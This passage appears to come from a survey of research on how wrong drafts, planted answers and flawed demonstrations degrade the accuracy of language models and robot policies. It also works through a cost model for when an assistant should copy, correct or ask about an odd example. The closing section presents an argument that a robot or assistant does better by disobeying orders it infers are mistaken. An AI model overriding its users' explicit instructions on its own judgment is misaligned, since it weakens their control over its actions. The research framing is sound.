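In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems along with one or two wrong solutions. They call the resulting loss of accuracy contextual drag. The problems came from four maths contests, two sets of exam-style questions (GPQA, on advanced science, and MMLU-Redux, on general knowledge), a code-reading test, and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. The prompt told the model to go through each given solution step by step, label it "Correct" or "Incorrect", and then write a correct solution, reusing any sound ideas.

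The drafts contained real mistakes made by the three open-weight models that did best on each task. The researchers kept only problems on which those models had given at least two right and two wrong answers, which left 10 to 21 problems per contest.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four contests. The number in an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

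| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0 | 83.1 | 82.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 76.1 | 61.6 | 57.4 |
| Nemotron-7B | 61.9 | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7 | 46.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1 | 36.2 | 35.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7 | 17.5 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 26.8 | 22.8 |
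| QwenR1-7B | 17.7 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| LlamaR1-8B | 11.0 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

With one wrong draft in context, GPT-5 and the two Gemini models lost 2 to 3 points, which could partly be chance, since there were only 60 problems. Most of the open models lost 13 to 16 points, and GPT-OSS-20B lost 33, about two-thirds of its score. Larger models in the same family did not reliably lose less, since Nemotron-32B lost slightly more than Nemotron-7B.

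Easy problems don't fully explain why the strongest models did well. GPT-5 scored 76.6 percent on one contest without a draft and lost nothing with one, whereas Nemotron-32B scored 80.4 percent on another without a draft and lost 15 points with one. But all the drafts came from weaker models, so GPT-5 and Gemini were checking mistakes they were unlikely to make themselves. Cheng and colleagues tested these three models only on the contests, because of the cost. All three now have successors, which may behave differently.

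The open models often lost more on other tasks. On MMLU-Redux, Nemotron-32B's accuracy fell from 67 percent to 33 percent with one wrong draft in its context and to 20 percent with two. These figures cover only the questions that good models sometimes get wrong, about a fifth of the benchmark, so the loss over all the questions would be much smaller.

Extra attempts helped some models. On one contest, a wrong draft lowered Nemotron-7B's score by 15 points when it had one attempt, but by only 1 point when it had five attempts and only one had to succeed. GPT-OSS-20B still lost 20 to 43 points with five attempts.

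Drag matters for the common technique of having a model improve its own answer over several rounds. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy gradually fell when it did this, but rose when it answered the question many times independently and the researchers took the most common answer.

### How much of the draft survives

In the Game of 24, a player must combine four whole numbers into an expression worth 24, using each number once. Cheng and colleagues used this game to measure how closely a new answer follows a draft. They wrote each expression as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where branches join. The tree edit distance between two expressions is the fewest items that must be added, removed or relabelled to turn one tree into the other.

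Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 5 and 7, and the draft is $(7+5)\times(2+1)$, which equals 36. One correct answer, $(7+5)\times(2\times1)$, is one change away, because only the second plus sign differs. Another correct answer, $(7+1)\times(5-2)$, is four changes away.

On average, models gave answers closer to a wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had no draft, even after the researchers deleted the permission to reuse sound ideas. Together with the lower scores, this suggests that the models kept parts of the draft's approach while trying to write a new solution. Staying close to a draft is not a fault in itself, as the first correct answer shows.

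### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

Cheng and colleagues also gave six open models a stronger version of the bug warning that had barely helped Codex. Their prompt repeatedly described the draft as incorrect and told the model not to copy its final answer.

The warning's effect varied widely between models. For the two Nemotron and two Qwen3 models, the average loss on the contests fell by about half, to between 5 and 8 points. GPT-OSS-20B lost 32 points, almost as many as before, and GPT-OSS-120B's loss rose from 14 points to 29.

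On MMLU-Redux, five of the six models scored 4 to 13 points higher with a draft marked as wrong than with no draft. The researchers point out that this test depends more on knowledge than on reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the questions are multiple-choice, so the warning rules out one option. With four options, that would raise the chance of guessing correctly from 25 to 33 percent.

The researchers also looked at runs in which the model identified the draft as wrong without being told. In these runs, GPT-OSS-20B scored 9 to 24 points lower on the contests than it did without a draft, while Nemotron-7B scored 4 to 15 points higher. Selecting these runs favours the models, because mistakes are probably easier to identify on problems the model handles well, so Nemotron's gain may come from the selection. GPT-OSS-20B lost accuracy despite this advantage, which shows that reading a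 wrong draft can lower a model's accuracy even when the model rejects the draft.

### A user's mistake and the model's own

Unlike a draft, a suggested answer often comes without any working. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a wrong answer to enter a conversation. In one, the user includes a wrong guess with the question. In the other, the conversation already contains a wrong answer attributed to the model, and the user asks again without objecting. The researchers wrote these earlier turns themselves, so they could repeat the wrong answer as often as they liked.

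On 43 problems about geometric shapes, a wrong guess from the user lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 39 percent on average, and wrong answers attributed to the model lowered it by 37 percent. If a model had always solved a problem correctly, the planted answer was a random whole number from 0 to 100, so it was not necessarily a mistake the model was likely to make.

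On coding problems, the drop was 45 percent after a user's wrong solution and 36 percent after five wrong turns attributed to the model, which Nam and colleagues summarise as a 40 percent drop. From 511 problems, they chose 50 for each model that it had already failed on its first try, and they planted the mistake that the model made most often. So the loss on ordinary coding work could be much smaller.

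Neither the user's statements nor the model's own earlier answers were consistently the worse source of error. On controversial claims, models switched from their usual side in 28 percent of answers when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18 percent when the user stated it.

Repetition made the effect stronger. Three small open models lost 10 to 42 percent of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests after one wrong turn, and 24 to 62 percent after five. On GPQA, Nam and colleagues also counted how often a model's wrong answer matched the planted one. Each question has three wrong options, so a third of wrong answers would match by chance. For Gemma2-9B, 70 percent matched after two wrong turns and 99 percent after ten. After a single guess from the user, the share ranged from 35 percent for Gemma2-2B, barely above chance, to 89 percent for Qwen2.5-3B.

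Models also repeat correct code from their context. When the planted code was correct but used an unusual method, Sonnet 4.6 produced the same program in all 50 attempts on three of five problems. Without the planted code, it wrote between 3 and 27 different programs for each.

This study provides less evidence about reasoning models than the one on drafts. GPT-4.1 and the small models don't reason at length before answering, and the researchers limited Gemini's reasoning to 2,048 tokens.

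### Mistakes that build up over a long task

In a long task, a model's context fills with its own answers, including any wrong ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this by having models keep a running total. The prompt gives each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names a word, and the model replies with the new total. An answer counts as correct if it follows from the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

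If every step had the same chance $p$ of being right, the number of steps a model could complete with an even chance of no mistakes would be

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If accuracy stayed constant, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right would have about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 98 percent, that falls to about 34 steps. In practice, accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100.

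Models were less accurate when more of the earlier answers were wrong, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Accuracy also fell just because the conversation got longer, but larger models largely overcame this. After 100 turns of correct history, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained mistakes.

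Self-conditioning makes new mistakes more likely, but a model can also carry an old mistake forward while doing every later step correctly. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a ledger with its thinking mode off, numbering each record as it went. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. When Serval then replaced one number in the model's earlier output with a value 10 too high, the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs.

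Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents and judged that about 20 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning in GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 percent in an online shopping test and 48 percent in a simulated household. They call these judgments subjective.

Thinking removed self-conditioning in the running-total task. With thinking on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in the history were wrong as when they were all correct. Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not remove self-conditioning in Gemma3 models.

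### Why thinking helps in one test and not the other

Both teams tested Qwen3 models with thinking on. Mistakes in the running total did not affect the models, but Qwen3-32B scored 16 points lower on the maths contests when it was given one wrong draft. The difference in results must therefore come from how the tests differ.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons for the immunity. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to succeed at a task instead of continuing the text in front of them. The software also deletes the model's reasoning after each turn, so the model has to reason afresh on the next one. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The models didn't need those answers, because the numbers for the sum were still in the conversation.

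The first reason can't be enough on its own, since the same kind of training did not protect Qwen3 from wrong drafts. In the contest test, the prompt included an instruction to examine the draft, so the mistake became part of the model's reasoning. Removing that instruction hardly changed Qwen3-32B's score. However, the shorter prompt still included an instruction to solve the problem correctly if the draft was wrong, which draws attention to the draft.

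Two other differences may matter more. A draft contains a whole argument, which can suggest a method, while a wrong total is a single number. The contest problems are also harder. A model that reliably adds two-digit numbers has little need for earlier answers, but Qwen3-32B solved only about half of the contest problems without help. A test could separate these two effects by giving models hard problems with only a wrong answer, and easy sums with full but faulty working. Nam and colleagues used wrong answers without working and found large losses, but mostly in models that did not reason at length.

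### When the goal is clear

In the flipped-label experiments, the examples were evidence of what the user wanted, so a model that followed them might have been right. A maths contest problem has one correct answer, and the model's task is to find it. When the model is also told that the draft is wrong, it has nothing left to infer about the user's intent.

The losses in these tests therefore come from failing to act on the intent, not from misreading it. Suppose the expense worker says, "I put that taxi under meals by mistake. Please file the next one correctly." An assistant with contextual drag would understand the request but still put the next taxi under meals more often than if it had never seen the mistake. Better inference about the worker's goal would not help, because the assistant has already inferred it correctly.

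The controversial claims are an exception. They have no agreed answer, and a user who states an opinion may be hoping for agreement, so a model that changes sides could be responding to what it infers the user wants.

### Checking, rewriting and deleting

Cheng and colleagues compared several ways of handling a wrong draft. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for six open models.

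| What the model had to work with | Maths contests | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No draft | 57.1 | 54.8 |
| Wrong draft, with an instruction to check it | 39.7 | 33.1 |
| Wrong draft, with no instruction to check it | 44.5 | 28.9 |
| Wrong draft, marked as wrong | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| Draft rewritten by the model | 56.0 | 36.0 |
| Draft filtered by the model | 57.0 | 54.4 |

Telling the models to check the draft raised their average score on GPQA by 4 points but lowered it on the contests by 5. The drop came from the two GPT-OSS models. GPT-OSS-20B scored 17.5 percent on the contests with the instruction and 40.1 percent without it. The other four models scored about the same on the contests either way, and the instruction raised their GPQA scores by 8 to 12 points.

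To rewrite a draft, the model corrects it and then solves the problem again with the corrected version in the prompt. This nearly restored the score on the contests but did little on GPQA. Filtering takes three steps:

1. The model plans a solution without seeing the draft.
2. It picks out the steps of the draft that are correct and fit the plan.
3. It solves the problem using only those steps.

On average, filtering reversed almost all of the damage on both tests, although some models did not fully recover. The researchers attribute the recovery to the plan, which the model makes before it reads any errors.

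However, the model could have achieved the same average by ignoring the draft, and with one step instead of three. Filtering is worthwhile only if the draft might contain something useful. When GPT-OSS-20B received a correct draft, its average on the contests rose from 50.7 to 73.4 percent. If a draft has probability $q$ of being correct, showing it to this model helps when

$$73.4\,q + 17.5\,(1-q) > 50.7$$

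which means that $q$ must be above 0.59. Someone who expects half the drafts to be wrong would do better to delete them all. For a model with less drag, the threshold would be lower.

Deleting all but the last few turns also helped Gemma3 12B keep an accurate running total for longer. This works because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, which isn't true of most conversations. Asking models to recheck the total at every turn had mixed results. Gemma3 models did better at first but then ran out of room for text, while the thinking versions of Qwen3 hardly improved and sometimes made new errors while checking.

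A reminder can work if it is exact. After Serval had corrupted the count, stating the true number before each message corrected the model within two steps in all 20 runs, but this requires knowing the true number. Other additions did harm. A block of irrelevant text before each message caused counting errors in every run. When Serval repeated the task's rules before each message, the model made mistakes in spotting duplicate records within 25 steps in all eight runs.

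### Training against the effect

Cheng and colleagues tried to train GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh whenever it found a mistake. They built 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. For a wrong draft, the training text contained a successful check ending in the verdict "Incorrect", followed by a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. For a correct draft, the text ended with the draft's answer.

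The training raised the model's average score when it was given a wrong draft by about 9 points, from 18 to 27 percent. Most of this gain came from one contest, where the score rose by 23 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised the average by less than 4 points.

Training the model to start afresh lowered its average score with a correct draft from 73.4 to 48.4 percent, slightly below the untrained model's score with no draft. At these scores, the trained model would do better than the original only if nearly three-quarters of the drafts were wrong, and in that case deleting the drafts would be better. The researchers call the method a proof of concept.

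Nam and colleagues instead put wrong answers in the prompts during reinforcement learning and rewarded the model for answering correctly anyway. Across three small models and six tests, this raised accuracy by 43 percent compared with ordinary reinforcement learning when the conversation contained earlier wrong answers, and by 60 percent when the user had suggested a wrong answer. Roboticists do something similar when they train a policy on poor trajectories with good actions as the targets.

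On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 72 percent when the user suggested a wrong answer. It scored 14 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 92 percent after training with planted errors. Rewarding correct answers to clean questions had apparently made the model much more willing to accept a suggestion.

The gains were smaller on new kinds of question. On GPQA, the same model rose from 7 to 28 percent, about what it would get by guessing among four options. It had mostly stopped copying the wrong answer without becoming good at the questions. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three, had no average gain on the logic and science tests, though it improved from 38 to 61 percent on social reasoning tests. The training also did not reliably help models improve their own answers over several attempts. Because the main tests used only wrong suggestions, they don't show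 whether a trained model would still accept a right one.

### Wrong answers beside right ones

Errors in a prompt can be useful if they come with corrections. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight worked maths examples and then a new question. In one version, each example had only a correct solution. In another, a wrong solution marked "Incorrect" came before the correct one. A third also explained the error.

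Showing correct and faulty solutions together, without explanations, worked best overall. Compared with showing only correct solutions, it raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on new problems and by 4.4 points when the model had to repair a faulty solution. Adding explanations to the pairs lowered scores by about 2 points on both tasks.

The wrong solutions also made the prompts longer, so the researchers tested whether length explained the gain. They gave the models 14 correct examples instead of eight, which brought the prompts to a similar length. The pairs still did better in more than 80 percent of comparisons. But on one dataset, Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model, solved 70 percent of the problems after seeing pairs and 78 percent after seeing only correct solutions.

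Unlike the wrong drafts, the errors in these prompts belong to other questions, so the model can't copy their answers, and each error appears next to a correct solution that shows what should have been different. A draft marked as wrong gives the model a method to avoid but no alternative. Alazraki and colleagues did not test reasoning models or prompts in which some errors had no correction. Their results therefore support pairing a known mistake with its correction, but not leaving unmarked mistakes among the examples.

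## What does a robot do with a flawed demonstration shown at run time?

T-REX, D-REX and most other robotics methods for learning from poor demonstrations retrain the robot for each task. Newer robots can use in-context imitation, where a trained policy takes a demonstration as input, as a language model takes a prompt, and acts on it without any change to its weights.

### Reading a demonstration

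*RoboSSM* (2025) sets out the standard form. The prompt $\mathcal{P} = \{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N\}$ contains $N$ demonstrations, and at each moment the policy predicts the robot's next action from the prompt and everything the robot has observed so far:

$$a_t = \pi(\mathcal{P}, o_{1:t})$$

Robots that take a demonstration at run time are usually trained by behavioural cloning, with the demonstration as an extra input. *Any2Act* (Ren, Wang et al., 2026) uses 1.2 million recordings of people operating robots remotely, covering 10,000 tasks. It pairs recordings of the same task made in different settings. The policy is given one recording and learns to predict the movements in the other, so it can't succeed by replaying the first.

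Any2Act converts every demonstration into what the robot would have seen and done. It uses images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, plus 19 numbers for the joints, grippers and wheeled base, recorded 30 times a second. The policy reads only about four seconds of the converted demonstration at a time. A tracker compares camera images to find the part that matches the robot's progress.

If the robot drops an object, the tracker can go back to the grasp so the robot tries again. Without this feature, average success on 12 real tasks fell from 65.1 to 54.1 percent. The feature helps with the robot's mistakes but not the demonstrator's.

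The training probably included few examples of how to handle a demonstrator's mistake, because Ren and colleagues paired two recordings only if they had the same sequence of grasps and releases. A recording in which the operator drops a cup and picks it up again has an extra grasp, so it would not normally be the demonstration paired with a clean performance.

Adding more demonstrations may not help either. Several imperfect flights revealed the helicopter pilot's intended path, but a policy has to be able to use the extra examples. *RoboSSM* reports that the performance of ICRT, an earlier policy trained with two demonstrations per prompt, dropped sharply when the prompt contained more than two.

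Some safeguards protect the robot from a language model's occasional bad trajectories rather than from flaws in the demonstration. *Robust Instant Policy* (Oh, Salcedo-Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) has the model propose several trajectories and combines them in a way that gives outliers little weight. If the demonstration contains an error, most of the proposals may share it.

### One motion, several goals

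Suppose someone guides a robot's arm to pick up a red cup on the left and put it on a tray. They may want the robot to move the red cup, any cup, or whatever is on the left. The motions are the same in each case, and the difference matters only when the objects are somewhere else.

Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ICLR*, tried to make the goal clearer by adding a line of five points to the demonstration's camera images, showing where the gripper goes next. On new simulated tasks, their best version succeeded 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 16 percent for ICRT. A version that learned to predict such lines but had none in its prompts reached 30 percent. The lines follow the path the gripper actually took, although the researchers describe them as conveying intent. If the demonstrator reached for the wrong cup, the line would lead there too. The experiments don't test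 such mistakes, because the demonstrations came from experts and the researchers removed the unsuccessful ones.

A robot can also get the task wrong after a correct demonstration, so a wrong action does not always mean that it copied someone's mistake. Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026), in *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, trained a policy on only three ways of folding a sweater. When the demonstration showed a fold from the bottom up, the robot made that fold in 15 of 25 trials and folded a sleeve in the rest. A version given a written instruction instead of a demonstration succeeded in all 25. In a separate drawing task, policies could copy new drawings only after training on many different ones, and they kept improving as the number of different training drawings rose to about 1,000.

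### When the demonstration contradicts the instruction

Ren and colleagues measured how much Any2Act's planned movements depend on the demonstration. For each of six tasks, they took 50 two-second stretches of recorded movement and had the policy predict them. With five different demonstrations of the right task, the average error in the arm's joint angles varied little, from 32.0 to 35.7 thousandths of a radian, or about 2 degrees. With demonstrations of other tasks, it rose by 59 percent, from 34.0 to 54.1 thousandths. The increase was smallest for throwing away rubbish, at 7.6 thousandths, and largest for putting a lid on a pot, at 42.1 thousandths.

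Ordinary differences between good demonstrations therefore had little effect on accuracy. This doesn't show that the policy would be unaffected by a mistake, since nobody added mistakes to the demonstrations.

The researchers then gave a real robot an instruction and a demonstration that either matched or contradicted it, for example by showing a different object or order of steps. They ran 50 trials of each task in each condition. The table shows how often the robot completed the instructed task and how often it followed the instructed order of steps.

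| Task | Success, matching | Success, contradicting | Instructed order, matching | Instructed order, contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a tissue box | 78% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up a crisp canister | 66% | 42% | 100% | 80% |
| Put three items in a pot | 86% | 24% | 96% | 14% |
| Put a vase and a cup in a box | 74% | 40% | 100% | 32% |
| Move books into a box | 52% | 8% | 90% | 22% |
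| Pour water | 48% | 14% | 92% | 12% |
| Average | 67.3% | 23.7% | 96.3% | 43.3% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that the policy does what the demonstration shows, not only what the instruction or the scene suggests. They encouraged this by leaving the instruction out of a fifth of the training examples. This is reasonable when people demonstrate things that are hard to put into words. But if someone asks for the tissue box and picks up the wrong object by mistake in the demonstration, the robot will probably fail to do what they asked.

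The instruction may still have had some influence, since the robot completed the instructed task in nearly a quarter of the trials with a contradicting demonstration. But some of these successes came from tasks where the order didn't affect the result. In the vase and cup task, at least 8 percent of trials succeeded in an order other than the instructed one. Ren and colleagues don't report how often the robot completed the task as demonstrated, so in some of the failures it may have been confused instead of copying the demonstration.

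All the contradicting demonstrations were competent performances of something else. None was a clumsy attempt at the right task.

### Demonstrations with deliberate flaws

Very few tests vary the flaws in a demonstration given to a robot at run time. Patel and colleagues ran a small one with simulated drawing, in which the robot watches a person draw a figure and then draws it on a board at a different angle. They altered the demonstration in three ways and measured the error in the robot's drawing.

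| Change to the demonstration | Drawing error |
|---|---|
| None | 3.43 |
| 1.25 times slower | 3.64 |
| Shaky line | 3.69 |
| Three pauses | 4.26 |

Pauses increased the error the most, by 24 percent. The policy follows the demonstration step by step, looking up the part that matches its own progress, and a pause may make that part harder to find.

These changes affect how the person draws but not which figure they draw. A line in the wrong place would be a harder test, because the policy would have to infer whether the person intended it. Since the policy uses each part of the demonstration to guide its next movement, it would probably copy the line.

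### GPT-6 Astra with one demonstration

A general language model might be better at working out what a demonstrator meant. In September 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a robot policy, with no robot-specific training (*An Unexpected Robot Policy*, 2026). The model used camera images to choose where to move each gripper, and ordinary software turned its choices into joint movements. Its average success rate across 42 simulated tasks was 22.5 percent, higher than that of any of the 40 trained robot policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard.

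Zhang and colleagues then added one correct demonstration of the same task, recorded with the objects in different places. They compared the conditions on 340 pairs of task and layout, with one attempt at each pair in each condition.

| What Astra received | Successes | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 78 (22.9%) | – | – |
| Images and gripper positions | 61 (17.9%) | 31 | 48 |
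| A description in words | 44 (12.9%) | 18 | 52 |

If demonstrations made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely. A split as uneven as 31 to 48 would then happen about 7 percent of the time, so the drop with images could be due to chance. A split as uneven as 18 to 52 would happen less than 0.1 percent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues are cautious about the cause. Astra may already have understood the tasks but lacked the precision to carry them out, in which case an example would add little. On the 15 tasks it never solved without a demonstration, it succeeded in only 2 of 150 attempts with images and in none with text. It may also have copied positions that were right for the demonstration's layout but wrong for its own. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations from the effects of the demonstration's format, the longer prompt or chance. It also doesn't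 show how several demonstrations, or one from the same layout, would affect the results.

The prompts already contained the instruction and explained how the task is scored, so a demonstration could add little information about the goal. If a correct demonstration can lower success, researchers testing a flawed one need to compare it with a correct one as well as with no demonstration.

How the model receives the demonstration may matter too. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra for planning and a separately trained policy for grasping. Their agent starts with still images and a text outline of the demonstration, and opens a short clip when it needs more detail. In one episode, after the gripper closed on top of a coffee pot, the agent watched the matching clip and then took the pot by the handle. Success on a set of altered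 simulated tasks rose from 92.6 percent without the demonstration to 96.5 percent with it. On long tasks with rearranged objects, the agent succeeded 72 percent of the time without the video, 66 percent with the whole video and 84 percent with the clips.

Two of the agent's instructions deal with ways a demonstration can mislead. One is to find every object with its own cameras instead of using positions from the video. When the goal has changed, the other lists the parts of the demonstration that no longer apply. With this help, the agent solved 90 to 100 percent of the tasks with altered goals. Any2Act's robot received no such warning about its contradicting demonstrations.

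### Training a model to do better than its context

In-context imitation trains a policy to act like another demonstrator, but a different training target can teach a model to do better than the behaviour in its context.

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, from Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, works this way. Its context $D$ is a record of situations, actions and the rewards they earned, which may come from an expert, a learning algorithm or random behaviour. Whatever the quality of the record, the model has to predict the best action $a^*$ in a new situation $s$:

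$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E} \sum_{j} -\log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D_j)$$

Here $M_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to an action, and $D_j$ is the first $j$ entries of the record, so the model trains on both short and long records.

Suppose someone has pressed button A 40 times for an average reward of 0.4, and button B 10 times for an average of 0.8. A behavioural clone would usually press A, because the person did, but the Decision-Pretrained Transformer would almost certainly press B.

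Lee and colleagues tested it on problems of this kind with five options and noisy rewards. Given a fixed record, it chose better than a rule that picks the option with the highest average reward so far, which can choose badly after one lucky reward. It matched Thompson sampling, a standard method that allows for uncertainty. When it could choose its own actions, it explored about as well as algorithms designed for exploration. In some problems, it also learned to use patterns in the rewards that the algorithm that produced its training records did not use.

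The model doesn't need to infer what a demonstrator wanted, because the rewards show which actions worked. Training requires a known best action for every training task, or a way to compute one.

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) separates the algorithm that produces the context from the expert that supplies the target actions. In principle, the context could consist of flawed human demonstrations without rewards, paired with correct target actions. The model might then learn how people tend to go wrong, provided that the people in the training data made the same kinds of mistake as its eventual users. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem would not rule this out, because the target actions supply the missing information about people's goals.

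Any2Act does something close to this with demonstrations from human videos and other robots. Even after conversion, these demonstrations contain distortions, such as tracking errors and differences in how the arms bend. For each source, Ren and colleagues trained a small add-on with 200 pairs, each with a distorted demonstration as the input and the robot's own correct movements as the target. Average success rose from 32 to 58 percent with human videos, and from about 1 percent to around 50 with recordings from two other robots. These flaws come from recording and conversion, so the test doesn't show that the same training would work for a person's slips or false beliefs.

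Algorithm Distillation trains a model on records of a reinforcement-learning algorithm practising a task. The model learns to predict each action the algorithm took, from early failures to later successes, even when the action was poor. This is meant to teach the model how behaviour improves, so that it can get better at a new task without a change to its weights. Lee and colleagues argue that their own method makes better use of an existing record of a new task, because it is trained to predict the best action rather than the learner's next one.

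Mirchandani and colleagues (2023) used language models to continue a series of improving trajectories. If each attempt in the prompt is better than the one before, the natural continuation is an even better attempt. The tendency to continue patterns, which led Codex to write more bugs, could then be useful.

The table compares these methods with those that learn from ranked demonstrations.

| Method | Where the information about quality comes from | What a new task requires |
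|---|---|---|
| T-REX | A ranking of the demonstrations | A ranking, then training and practice |
| D-REX | The assumption that added noise makes behaviour worse | Demonstrations, then training and practice |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Best actions in training, rewards in the context | A record with rewards |
| Algorithm Distillation | Improvement over each learning history | Attempts with rewards |
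| Continuing an improving series | The order of the trajectories | Several attempts in order of quality |
| In-context imitation | None | One or more demonstrations |

The run-time methods avoid new training for each task, but most still need rewards or an ordering of the demonstrations. In-context imitation needs neither, so it is the easiest to use but has the least protection against a bad demonstration.

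### Demonstrators limited by their controls

Some demonstrations are poor because of the equipment. A joystick may move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, so even an expert's movements are slow and jerky. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* describes a method that rewards progress towards the goal and ignores the demonstrator's actions.

The method gives each state in a demonstration a value of $\delta^{T-t}$, where $T-t$ is the number of steps left and $\delta$ is slightly below 1. The robot then practises by trial and error, earning a reward when it moves to a state with a higher value. Earlier versions gave a value of zero to states that no demonstration contained, which discouraged the robot from trying shortcuts. The new method fills in values between two states that have high-confidence values. If the robot leaves the demonstrated route 20 steps from the end and rejoins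 it four moves later, 4 steps from the end, the states along the way count as 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 steps from the goal. Each move therefore counts as four steps of progress.

In a grid where the demonstrator could move only in straight lines, the robot found the diagonal route. On a real arm with joystick demonstrations, the new method picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a behavioural clone. SSRR, which learns from added noise, did not learn a successful policy from constrained demonstrations in a simulated pushing task.

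The method assumes that the demonstrator reaches the right goal and does as well as the controls allow. It also needs a clear end state, so it suits a task like placing a cup better than one like wiping a table.

A method that relies on practice can't improve on a demonstration as soon as the robot sees it. An in-context policy can act immediately, but it would probably reproduce much of the slowness of a joystick demonstration. Any2Act's training varied the speed of demonstrations only between 0.8 and 1.25 times the original, which would not teach a policy to turn a 100-second movement into a 12-second one.

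## When should a model correct an example instead of following it?

A model that copies every demonstration also copies the mistakes, but if it always relies on its prior knowledge instead, it ignores local rules such as a company's rule about dinners. When a single example looks odd, whether to correct it depends on how likely it is to be a mistake and how much harm would come from wrongly following or wrongly correcting it.

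### Putting a price on each error

The expense assistant has seen one client-dinner taxi under meals and now has to file another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying a slip costs 10, because someone has to find the receipt and refile it. Overriding an intended exception costs 30, because the assistant breaks a rule that the worker had followed correctly, and the worker has no reason to check. Asking costs 2, for the interruption. If $p$ is the probability that the worker made a slip, the expected costs are

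$$\text{copy} = 10p \qquad \text{correct} = 30(1-p) \qquad \text{ask} = 2$$

Correcting has a lower expected loss than copying when $30(1-p) < 10p$, which means $p > 0.75$. An assistant that can't ask should therefore copy a filing that it thinks is 70 percent likely to be a mistake. Asking has a lower expected loss than copying when $p$ is above 0.2, and a lower expected loss than correcting when $p$ is below about 0.93.

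The table applies these costs to the earlier example, in which one company in a hundred has the dinner rule and $\beta$ measures the worker's reliability.

| $\beta$ | Chance of a slip | Copy | Correct | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 9.7 | 0.8 | 2 | Correct |
| 3 | 83% | 8.3 | 5.1 | 2 | Ask |
| 5 | 40% | 4.0 | 18.0 | 2 | Ask |
| 7 | 8% | 0.8 | 27.5 | 2 | Copy |

For any costs, if $c_s$ is the cost of copying a slip and $c_e$ the cost of overriding an exception, correcting beats copying when

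$$p > \frac{c_e}{c_e + c_s}$$

Asking is more worthwhile when one answer settles many cases. If there are ten more dinner taxis to handle, the loss from a wrong guess is ten times as large but the loss from asking is still 2, so asking is best whenever $p$ is between 2 and 99 percent. The assistant should therefore ask early about anything that will recur.

Asking works less well when the worker has a false belief. A worker who thinks taxis count as meals will say so when asked, so the assistant will incur the penalty of 2 for asking and still get a wrong answer. The company's written policy would be a better source.

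The assistant can also make the correction and leave a note. If the note lets the worker undo a wrong correction at a cost of 5 instead of 30, correcting is better than copying when $p$ is above 33 percent and better than asking when $p$ is above 60 percent. This assumes the worker reads the notes.

### Why a robot might disobey

A robot faces the same choice when a person gives it orders. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when the car is going too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The person knows the goal but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot has only the orders from which to infer the goal.

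They measure the benefit of letting the robot decide by its autonomy advantage:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{person's order})\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward to the person. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so it never does better than the person's own decisions. Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot has a correct model of the person and takes the best action given everything it has learned from the orders, its expected advantage is never negative. Because it can always obey, it disobeys only when it expects to do better. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never makes mistakes.

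Suppose the worker tells the assistant where to file each receipt and is wrong 5 percent of the time. An assistant that always obeys will keep misfiling 5 percent of receipts. An assistant that infers the categories from many orders will eventually disobey only the mistaken orders. A less reliable worker has more to gain from this inference but has to wait longer for it, because the assistant learns less from each order.

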